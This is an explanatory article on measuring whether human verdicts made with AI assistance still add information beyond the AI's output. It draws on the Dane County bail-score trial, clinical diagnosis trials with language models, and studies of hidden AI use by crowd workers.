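# Measuring whether AI-assisted human judgments remain independent of the assisting AI

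## What it means for a judgment to be independent of the AI

People who label data, review legal filings or check facts now often see an AI's suggestion as they work. A verdict that a person gives after seeing an AI's output about the same item is an *assisted judgment*, and one given without any such output is an *unassisted judgment*. Companies and regulators commonly treat assisted judgments as a human check on the AI, which makes sense only if the verdicts add something that the AI's output did not already contain. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether they do, all of which depend on what it means for a verdict to be independent of the AI.

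Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters recruited online through Prolific whether single sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. In some versions of the task, raters also saw the output of an AI fact-checker, including its search results, passages from web pages, its reasoning, and an overall rating with a confidence score. Raters could do their own research online before choosing. If the fact-checker and the rater both judge a sentence accurate, their agreement is a reason to trust the sentence more when the rater looked into the matter and would have caught a mistake. If the rater only glanced at the fact-checker's output and picked the same option, the agreement adds no evidence, and any error in the fact-checker's rating is recorded as a human judgment.

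A rater who copied the fact-checker's ratings would have been more accurate than the average rater working without it. On the 1,918 test sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time and the average unassisted rater 75.1%.

Arguments for keeping people involved tend to assume a rater who can correct the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread recommendation to give a person the power to override the AI in lending, hiring and healthcare, and points out that this assumes people can correct the AI's failures when they occur. Lawmakers make the same assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as the safeguard behind European law's rules on human intervention and oversight, and recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the overseer agreed with the system, to check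 for rubber-stamping.

### Three senses of independence

Let Y be the truth about an item, A the AI's answer, H0 the person's unassisted judgment and H1 their assisted judgment. Researchers take Y from *ground truth*, a correct answer whose source depends on neither the AI nor the raters under test. *Agreement with the AI* is the share of items on which the person's judgment equals A.

A verdict has *causal independence* if it would have been the same had the AI's answer, A, been different. H0 has this property because the person never sees A, but H1 has it only when the person ignores A.

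*Error independence* holds when the person is equally likely to err on items the AI gets wrong and on items it gets right, or P(H ≠ Y | A ≠ Y) = P(H ≠ Y | A = Y). H may be either kind of judgment.

The most important property of a human check is *added information*, which is how much the person's verdict helps us determine the truth once we know the AI's output. Formally, if Y is the truth, A is the AI's output and H is the person's verdict, then H adds information when P(Y | A, H) differs from P(Y | A) for at least some values of H.

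A verdict can have one of these properties and lack the others. A rater who never looks at the AI and tosses a coin for each sentence gives verdicts that have causal independence and error independence but carry no information about whether the sentence is correct. A second rater also never looks at the AI, but applies the same checklist to the same search results as the fact-checker and so always reaches the same answer. These verdicts are causally independent, but they add nothing because the rater's errors coincide with the fact-checker's on every item. A third rater reads the AI's panel closely, notices that a passage in it concerns another person of the same name, and rejects the rating. This verdict lacks causal independence, since the rater might never have found the passage without the panel, but it provides a good deal of information that the rating did not.

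Some researchers use a procedure to ensure causal independence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) criticises the usual arrangement, in which a person decides after seeing the AI's output, because the person must then tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. In its alternative, a person and an AI each make an initial decision alone, and a human then approves the final choice. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure did better than AI advice with explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin flip. In those cases, people had no knowledge for the procedure to protect.

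The checklist case is probably the more common trouble. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI who both draw on a common pool of sources, and define *overlap* as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given the person's expertise. They also define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that it allows someone who uses it optimally, where a loss is a number attached to each kind of wrong decision. Writing v for this value, the marginal value of the AI to the person is

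v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Amin and colleagues want to know what an AI adds to a human decision-maker. Someone who relies on the human as a check wants to know the reverse, v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A), the value of the person's verdict to somebody who already has the AI's answer. Neither quantity can be worked out from how well the human and the AI each perform alone. In one of the paper's medical examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's bedside observations nor the AI's reading of the laboratory results can alone raise its probability above the threshold for treatment, but the two together can.

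An assisted rater should take in what the AI has to offer and still reject its answer if it is wrong. Total independence is not the goal, because a rater who refuses to look at a good fact-checker throws evidence away. An additional signal can never make a perfectly rational decision-maker's decisions worse on average, but real people can misuse it. Amin and colleagues concentrate on *correlation neglect*, which is treating the AI's recommendation as if it rested on separate evidence. A doctor who does not realise that the recommendation already takes account of the test results will count those results twice and become too sure. In their model, assistance lowers the quality of decisions exactly when the harm from such distortions exceeds the marginal value of the AI's information.

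### Goldman's follower

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking how a layperson should count experts. Nine experts who agree look more credible than one who disagrees, unless eight of the nine are only repeating the ninth. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers base their opinions entirely on the guru's. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things, but a follower's agreement gives an outsider no further reason to accept the guru's view. As Alexandra (2014) explains the argument, treating that agreement as a further reason counts the same evidence twice.

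Goldman then extends the point to followers who are not blind. Even if a follower agrees with the leader only 80% of the time, or only 40%, his agreement adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The corresponding term for AI assistance is *echo*, meaning a rater who accepts the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong.

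The proof uses Bayes' rule in the form that multiplies odds. Let a sentence be either accurate or inaccurate, and let both the AI and the rater rate it accurate. Then

odds that it is accurate = prior odds × [P(A = accurate | Y = accurate) / P(A = accurate | Y = inaccurate)] × [P(H1 = accurate | A = accurate, Y = accurate) / P(H1 = accurate | A = accurate, Y = inaccurate)].

The first bracket is what the AI's answer contributes to the odds. The second is what the rater contributes once that answer is known. It equals how often the rater accepts the answer when it is right, divided by how often they accept it when it is wrong. The rater changes the odds only if this ratio differs from 1. For a blind follower it is 1/1, and for a rater who accepts 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones it is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1.

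Frequent agreement alone is no sign of copying. Two somewhat reliable sources will agree more often than chance because both track the truth, and Goldman, crediting Richard Jeffrey, notes that the dependence that matters is what remains once the truth is held fixed. He describes two ways a second person's belief can have weight of its own, one of which passes through the expert. The second person may form the belief without relying on the first, as with two eyewitnesses. Or the second person may listen to the expert's reasons, think of objections the expert never considered, find that the objections fail, and agree. This person has learned from the expert but was still poised to reject the claim had it been false. A fact-checking rater who follows up the AI's quotations is in the same position. A single agreement does not show whether a rater checked, because a rater who did not check can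 tick the same box.

In a comment that Goldman reports, the philosopher John Pollock proposed that outsiders presume by default that one expert's opinion is independent of another's, given the truth. Goldman answers that two people in the same field very often share some third influence, even when neither has influenced the other. The same objection applies to a rater and an AI that rely on the same web page.

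Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. Zach Barnett defends a related view, that agreement is worth only as much as a single opinion if it could have been predicted with certainty. This test is narrower than Goldman's, because nobody can predict with certainty the next decision of a rater who accepts 95% of answers at random, but the rater's acceptance is still uninformative about the answer.

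The dispute matters most to laypeople who can only guess at the experts' habits. Someone running a trial with ground truth can instead count how often participants accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the second bracket is 1, whether or not the general principle holds.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 items with the same two possible answers, and each answer is correct for 50 of them. The AI is right on 80 items. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the rates below don't depend on which answer is correct.

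Unassisted raters are right on 60 of the 80 items that the AI gets right (75%) and on 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong (50%), so their accuracy is 70%. They also happen to agree with the AI on 70% of the items. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree with it on the 60 items that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong.

Suppose two raters see the AI's answers to 100 items, 80 of which the AI got right. The first rater, an echo, accepts 95% of the answers whether they are right or wrong, which means 76 of the 80 right answers and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. This rater agrees with the AI on 95% of items and is correct on 77%, from the 76 right answers accepted and the one wrong answer overridden. The second, a discriminating rater, accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. This rater agrees with the AI on 80% of items (72 + 8) and is correct on 84% (72 +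 12). Always accepting the AI's answer would give 80% accuracy, known as the *deference baseline*.

| Rater | Gives the AI's answer when it is right | Gives the AI's answer when it is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Chance that the AI is right if the rater agrees | Chance that the AI is right if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 75% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 86% | 67% |
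| Echo | 95% | 95% | 77% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Discriminating | 90% | 40% | 84% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Always accepts | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% | no such cases |

The echo is seven points more accurate than the unassisted rater, but the last two columns show that its verdicts carry no information about whether the AI is right. An unassisted rater's agreement raised the chance that the AI was right from 80% to 86%, and a disagreement lowered it to 67%. The echo's verdict leaves the chance at 80% either way. A gain in accuracy over unassisted work therefore does not prove that the rater's judgment adds information, and an evaluation that compared only accuracy would mistake this loss for an improvement in the human check.

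The unassisted raters also show that causal independence does not guarantee error independence. They never saw the AI's answers, yet they erred on 25% of the items it got right and 50% of the items it got wrong. Some items are harder for everyone, or mislead people and software in the same way. The raters' verdicts still add information, even though their errors are correlated with the AI's.

How much information a human verdict adds to the AI's answer depends on its use. If the only aim is to pick the likelier answer for each item, the unassisted verdict adds nothing, because the AI is still more likely to be right when the two disagree. Amin and colleagues show that under logarithmic loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth, which measures how much uncertainty the signal removes. The AI's answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty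 about an item, compared with one bit for a fair coin. Adding the unassisted verdict reduces this to 0.69, while adding the discriminating rater's verdict instead reduces it to 0.57. Adding the echo's verdict leaves it at 0.72. The small reduction from the unassisted raters can still be useful. They disagree with the AI on 30 items, which include ten of its 20 errors, so an organisation that sent those items to a third reader would recheck half of the AI's errors. The echo overrides the AI on five items, which include one of its errors.

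A rater can have good reasons to echo the AI. Suppose a rater sees only the AI's answer, knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, and has no more insight than the unassisted raters. Because the AI is right in two thirds of the disagreements, this rater does best by accepting every answer, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%. It also makes the rater useless as a check on the AI. The rater, whose employer may score accuracy, therefore has different interests from someone who reads the verdict as a second opinion.

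Agreement does no better than accuracy as a summary. The discriminating rater agrees with the AI on 80% of items. An echo who accepts 80% of answers regardless has the same agreement, and is correct on 64 + 4 items, or 68%. One of them catches 12 of the AI's 20 errors and the other catches four while throwing out 16 right answers. Schoeffer and colleagues make this separation between the quantity and the quality of reliance the centre of their framework. Their formula for a rater who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, with acceptance rate a and AI accuracy p, is

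accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

Whenever the AI is better than chance, this expression rises with a and reaches p only at a = 1. An echo can therefore get closer to the deference baseline by accepting more often, but can never beat it. Apart from luck in a small sample, a rater who beats the baseline must have accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. A rater who falls short of it may or may not have done so, as the unassisted raters' 70% shows. To find out, one has to split the results by whether the AI was right and compare the two acceptance rates.

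By beating the baseline, the discriminating rater also achieves *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The rater is 84% accurate with the AI, compared with 70% unassisted and 80% for the AI alone.

### Reliance, right and wrong

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right separates two kinds of failure. *Over-reliance* is doing worse with assistance than without it on items the AI gets wrong. The echo is correct on 5% of those items, compared with 50% for unassisted raters. *Under-reliance* is staying wrong on items where the AI offered the right answer. Even the discriminating rater does this on 10% of those items.

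Many authors use the words more loosely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that ten took what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting any wrong answer from the AI as over-reliance. In the example, unassisted raters gave the AI's wrong answer on half of the items it got wrong, so the traditional count would have them over-relying on an AI they never saw. The discriminating rater would get a score of 40%, although assistance made this rater better on those items. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing assisted with unassisted raters on the items where the AI's rating is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on an AI assistant for legal review, similarly counts as over-reliance the wrong recommendations that assisted reviewers followed but unassisted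 reviewers handled correctly.

Another approach compares a person's judgment with the one they made before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ: the person keeps a correct answer, abandons a correct answer for wrong advice, gives up a wrong answer for correct advice, or keeps a wrong answer. When the first answer already matches the advice, nothing can be inferred. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. These measures and *weight of advice* (how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two) require a first answer, which many workplaces never collect. Even when researchers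 have a first answer, the simple measures can mislead. Raees and Papangelis point out that the share of agreements and the share of switched decisions, each of which appeared in eight of their 22 experiments, don't show whether the agreeing or the switching was correct.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are results that can have various causes. One is *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's answer without giving due weight to evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes flight crews who followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and who cross-checked less when the automation was present. Another cause is *anchoring*, a shift of the verdict toward a value seen beforehand that is larger than the value justifies as evidence. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 5 points out of 10 might settle on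 7 after seeing that a grading program gave it 8. Whether this is anchoring depends on how well the program's scores track the quality of essays. If they track it better than the teacher's do, 7 may be the best estimate available.

Averages can hide these effects in either direction. In the echo's case, a harmful change looked like a gain. Jain and colleagues found opposing effects on sentences where their fact-checker's confidence was low. Raters who saw its ratings, evidence and reasoning did better than unassisted raters where the rating was right, and worse where it was wrong. The two effects largely offset each other, and overall accuracy showed no statistically significant improvement. A reader who saw only the overall figure might conclude that the raters had ignored the assistant.

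Comparing how often people accept the AI's right and wrong answers can also mislead, because people rarely see only the answer. Jain and colleagues point out that a wrong overall rating may come with search results and passages that are correct and useful. The AI may also show a confidence score. Suppose an AI marks 60 of 90 answers as high-confidence, of which 54 are right, and 30 as low-confidence, of which 18 are right. A rater who knows nothing about the subject accepts every high-confidence answer and tosses a coin for each of the others. On average, this rater accepts 63 of the 72 right answers (88%) and 12 of the 18 wrong ones (67%). The rater seems able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap comes entirely from the AI's confidence score. Only information beyond the AI's whole output counts as added by the person, so researchers must compare acceptance of right and wrong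 answers among items with the same confidence score, where this rater's two rates would be equal.

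## Trials that compare raters with and without AI help

The most direct way to learn how an AI affects people's judgments is to show its output to a randomly chosen group of raters and compare their judgments with those of raters who don't see it. Because the assignment is random, the unassisted judgments show, on average, how the assisted raters would have judged alone. Researchers can then compare the groups' accuracy, how often each gives the AI's answer, and how these change on items the AI gets wrong. Many trials report only accuracy, which would have made the echo in the worked example look like a success.

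### Randomising people, cases or both

The simplest design randomises people to work with or without AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 53 participants worked with AI and 44 without, completing 556 case evaluations in total. Nobody in the unassisted group saw the study's AI, so its output could not influence their judgments. The statistical drawback is that the 556 evaluations come from only 97 people, so a few unusually good diagnosticians in one group can raise its score on every case they see.

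Randomising cases removes that problem, because each person's assisted judgments are compared with their own unassisted ones. It creates another problem, *spillover*, where help on one case changes how the person judges a different case. A judge who sees a risk score in half of all hearings may learn what raises the score and start weighing the same factors in the other half. The unassisted judgments then move closer to the AI's, and the trial understates the AI's influence.

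Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, randomised pairs of physician and case. Each of 13 family physicians drew cases at random from a pool of 40, and a computer then decided whether the AI would help with each one. The statistical model gives every physician and every case its own baseline, so that differences in physician skill or case difficulty are not mistaken for an effect of the AI. The team also accepted no more than one physician from any clinic, to keep participants from influencing one another. Neither step rules out spillover between cases seen by the same physician. Because 13 physicians are few to generalise from, the researchers re-estimated the main result 13 times, leaving out a different physician each time, and it held up.

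Raters always know whether they can see an AI's suggestions, so a trial can blind only other people. Blinding matters most for the people who mark the answers, because a marker who knew which raters had AI help might grade one group more leniently. Cusacovich and colleagues gave three family physicians the submitted diagnoses, the AI's suggestions and the correct answer for each case, without indicating whether the diagnosing physician had been shown the suggestions. When the outcome is something a third person later does, as in the trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, that person must not know whether the rater had AI help.

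### The Dane County bail trial

A person arrested in Dane County soon appears before a judge (there, a court commissioner), who sets the conditions of release until the case is resolved. With a *signature bond*, the arrestee signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With *cash bail*, the arrestee must deposit money to be released. The judge may also see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is calculated from the arrestee's age and nine factors about criminal history. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and includes a yes-or-no flag for an elevated risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

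The PSA is a weighted index, much simpler than a language model, but it raises the same question of whether the person using it still judges independently. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, to their knowledge, the trial was the first randomised test of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case and gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and was the only person who knew which were pending, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

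In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn statement describing the events behind the arrest. The defence attorney sometimes described the arrestee's job, family and years in the county, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record. Judges could therefore know things that the PSA's formula leaves out, which they would need in order to add information to it.

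Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. To make spillover less likely, they kept only each arrestee's first case, so no judge decided about a person whose score had come up at an earlier hearing in the study. Spillover could still occur if judges learned in general how the PSA works, although the team cites separate tests that are consistent with no spillover.

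An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives full counts of how the judge's decisions compared with the PSA's recommendations. Staff calculated the recommendation even when they withheld it, so the comparison is possible in both groups.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
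| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA 69.9% of the time when the judge could not see it and 75.5% when the judge could, a rise of about 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The second figure alone would therefore overstate the PSA's influence. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, since the judge and the formula both respond to things such as a long criminal record.

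When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 89% after seeing it. The overall share of cases with cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Because the PSA changed who had to pay bail but left the total number of people about the same, a study that tracked only how often judges set bail would have missed this influence.

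### Errors that nobody can observe

It is harder to establish whether those changes were improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the arrestee would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct if the arrestee would not have. The court eventually learns whether a person given a signature bond commits a new crime, but nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision being tested determines which cases can be labeled right or wrong.

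The consequence is that nobody can calculate the judge's error rate in either group. Randomisation nonetheless makes it possible to calculate the difference between the two error rates. Let Y = 0 mean that the person would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Everybody with Y = 0 receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or an unnecessary cash bail, so in each group

P(Y = 0) = P(signature bond, Y = 0) + P(cash bail, Y = 0).

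Random assignment makes the left-hand side the same in both groups, apart from chance, although its value is unknown. If the PSA raises the first term on the right by one point, it must therefore lower the second by one point. The first term is observable because everyone it counts received a signature bond. The change in unnecessary cash bail can therefore be calculated, but not its level in either group.

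Imai and colleagues' draft includes counts that make the calculation concrete.

| Outcome | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

With the PSA, the share of people who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 1.07 points lower. The share who received one and committed no new crime was 0.67 points higher, so unnecessary cash bail must have been 0.67 points lower. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the judge's error rate was 1.74 points lower with the PSA. This difference is well within chance, because the simple comparison has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The data are compatible with a fall of nine points or a rise of five.

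Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics. They too found no statistically significant change in the judge's errors, overall or among women, men, white or non-white arrestees, and they describe the misclassification rate as unchanged. However, the trial may have been too small to detect an improvement. If the PSA only ever moved the judge toward its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points, or one and a half standard errors in the simple comparison. When an AI changes few decisions, a trial needs many cases to show whether those decisions improved.

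The calculation also depends on arrestees not knowing their PSA scores. If an arrestee learned that the PSA rated them a high risk and behaved differently, P(Y = 0) would no longer be the same in both groups. The *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, from the A2J Lab at Harvard Law School, which designed the study with the county, notes that the prosecuting and defence attorneys also had access to the PSA in the selected half of hearings. A defence attorney could have mentioned it to a client. The attorneys could also have argued differently because of it, so the 5.6 points measure the effect of giving the score to the judge and attorneys together, which may exceed its direct effect on the judge.

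Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder because a judge set bail in every case. When the judge set cash bail but the PSA would have granted a signature bond, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest and highest possible values of the difference in errors. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA in every case would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in missed crimes was generally not significant. They ran the same comparison for Llama 3, Meta's open language model, giving it the PSA's inputs and a prompt asking it to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 was also harsher than the human judge.

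Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. With new crime as the outcome, the analysis favours the judge over the PSA alone when an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a missed crime. Below that weight the result is ambiguous, and no weight between 0.01 and 100 favours the PSA alone. For new violent crime, which only about 5% of arrestees committed, the threshold is 0.35 in the 2024 version.

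This is some evidence that the judge did more than repeat the PSA's recommendations, though it is weaker than it looks. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge set it in about 25%. Most arrestees commit no new crime, so a more lenient decision-maker will impose less unnecessary bail even if they can't tell who is dangerous. A better test of the judge's overrides is whether, in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge correctly released people more often after seeing that recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear change there either, and concluded that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly."

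Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a limit in their definition of a correct decision, which considers only what a person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would commit a crime under either decision, even though it would not prevent the crime. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues considered behaviour under both decisions, but this required stronger assumptions. That analysis found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions, with suggestive signs that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. The 2025 results come from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method ahead of the final analysis.

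### Language models in diagnosis

Most recent trials of access to a language model come from medicine, where researchers can usually avoid selective labels by writing cases whose correct diagnosis they already know. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with conventional resources alone or with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as well. Expert graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

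The trial became a standard example of people failing to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The score measured the quality of a physician's reasoning and doesn't show whether physicians rarely took GPT-4's diagnosis, or took it often and did worse than GPT-4 for other reasons. These two possibilities have opposite implications for whether a physician's agreement with GPT-4 is useful as a second opinion.

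Later results have been more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The trial again scored physicians on a marking scheme, which does not record whether their plans were the same as GPT-4's.

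*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested, with 70 clinicians, a system that compared a clinician's own assessment with the AI's and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Average accuracy was 75% with traditional resources, 82% when the clinician went first, 85% when the AI went first, and 90% for the AI alone. The gains over traditional resources were significant, but the differences between the two orders and between assisted clinicians and the AI alone were not. Clinicians who weighed the disagreements carefully could have produced these results, but so could clinicians who mostly deferred to a more accurate AI. The summaries would have been a natural place for researchers to look for evidence of which happened.

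A larger effect appeared among beginners. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial in which 68 students each diagnosed three written cases. Students using ChatGPT-4o were correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those using only traditional resources. The assisted students also did better than the model alone, which would be a case of complementarity. The listed outcomes covered correctness, confidence and time taken, but not agreement with the model.

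A result like this needs careful interpretation because the deference baseline is hard to define for a chatbot. In the fact-checking and bail examples, the AI has one answer for each item, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks. A student can ask twice, paste in more of the case, or request a list of alternatives, and may get a better answer than the researchers got when they tested the model by itself. Assisted students could then score higher than the model did alone while copying everything it told them. The reverse is possible in Goh and colleagues' trial, where GPT-4 may have given physicians worse answers than it gave the researchers. To measure deference in these trials, researchers would have to save the conversations and compare each participant's verdict with the answer that participant saw.

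The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared physicians who did radiology tasks without AI advice with physicians who received advice in different formats. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher than in the control group with the model's standard output (interval −1.8 to 11.8) and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither difference was significant, but the study reports that the format had a large effect on accuracy. A trial of one interface is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the same model with a different interface.

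Cusacovich and colleagues measured physicians' agreement with the AI in both groups. The physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by a language model, which answered questions without revealing the diagnosis. In the assisted condition, a separate diagnostic system listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the unassisted condition, the system also listened but showed the physician nothing. The researchers could therefore compare every physician's diagnosis with the AI's, even when the physician had not seen the AI's.

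The main outcome was whether any of a physician's diagnoses, up to three per consultation, was correct. This happened in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was correct in 57% of assisted and 47.8% of unassisted consultations, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The main outcome makes added information hard to detect, because a physician with a free slot can add the AI's suggestion without changing their own opinion.

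When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations. Unassisted physicians, who never saw the suggestion, gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. The physicians and the AI worked from the same conversation, and some cases misled both. Only the 17-point difference can be an effect of seeing the suggestion, and it was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19, P = 0.09). The errors arose naturally, and there were too few to show whether the suggestion had an effect. Other researchers solve this problem by planting errors deliberately.

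One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the system. The team published its data and analysis code, so others can check the result. Other trials could make the same measurement with little extra work, since it needs only a record of what the AI would have suggested to the unassisted group.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain where people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose where the AI outperformed people.

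The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems older than current chatbots. The average also measures performance rather than agreement. People working with AI can do worse than the better of the two working alone because they rely on the AI too much or too little, and these problems call for opposite remedies.

### When the unassisted group has help

All of these comparisons assume that the unassisted group really works without AI. In Dane County, the court could ensure this by withholding the score. Elsewhere a rater may have a chatbot open in another window. Suppose a share c of the unassisted group secretly uses the same AI and behaves exactly like the assisted group. The measured effect is then

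measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect.

In the worked example, unassisted raters gave the AI's wrong answer on 50% of the items it got wrong, and the echo did so on 95%, so the AI's true effect was 45 points. If 30% of the unassisted raters secretly copied the AI as the echo does, the 50% would rise to 63.5% and the measured effect would fall to 31.5 points. The unassisted group's overall agreement with the AI would also rise, from 70% to 77.5%. The study would then overstate how similar people's own judgments are to the AI's and understate the AI's influence. If those raters secretly used a different model with different mistakes, the bias would be harder to predict, because it could make the unassisted group either more or less like the AI in the trial.

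In an early study of hidden AI use in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. From keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up that year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero later surveyed participants from an online research platform, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions.

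These figures come from writing tasks, where AI saves the most effort and leaves the most evidence. A rater who only ticks "accurate" or "inaccurate" leaves no text for a classifier to examine, and disabling copy and paste does little to stop a rater who reads the answer on a phone. The share of rating work affected could be lower or higher than a third. Researchers who want a reliable unassisted group have to supervise it, or at least track over time how often its ratings agree with those of popular chatbots.

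Raters can also receive AI help without looking for it. Google began placing AI-written answers above its ordinary search results in the United States in 2024, so a participant who is allowed to use the web may read an AI's answer before reaching any source. This affects any trial whose comparison group can use a search engine, including fact-checking studies that let unassisted raters do their own research online. Such a trial may therefore compare one kind of AI help with another. That comparison may suit a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic assistant, since its staff already use search engines, but it doesn't show what people conclude without AI.

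Cusacovich and colleagues instead told their physicians to use no outside diagnostic aids in either condition. They acknowledge that the comparison does not represent usual care, where a physician can look things up. The physicians worked from home, so the restriction depended on them following instructions.

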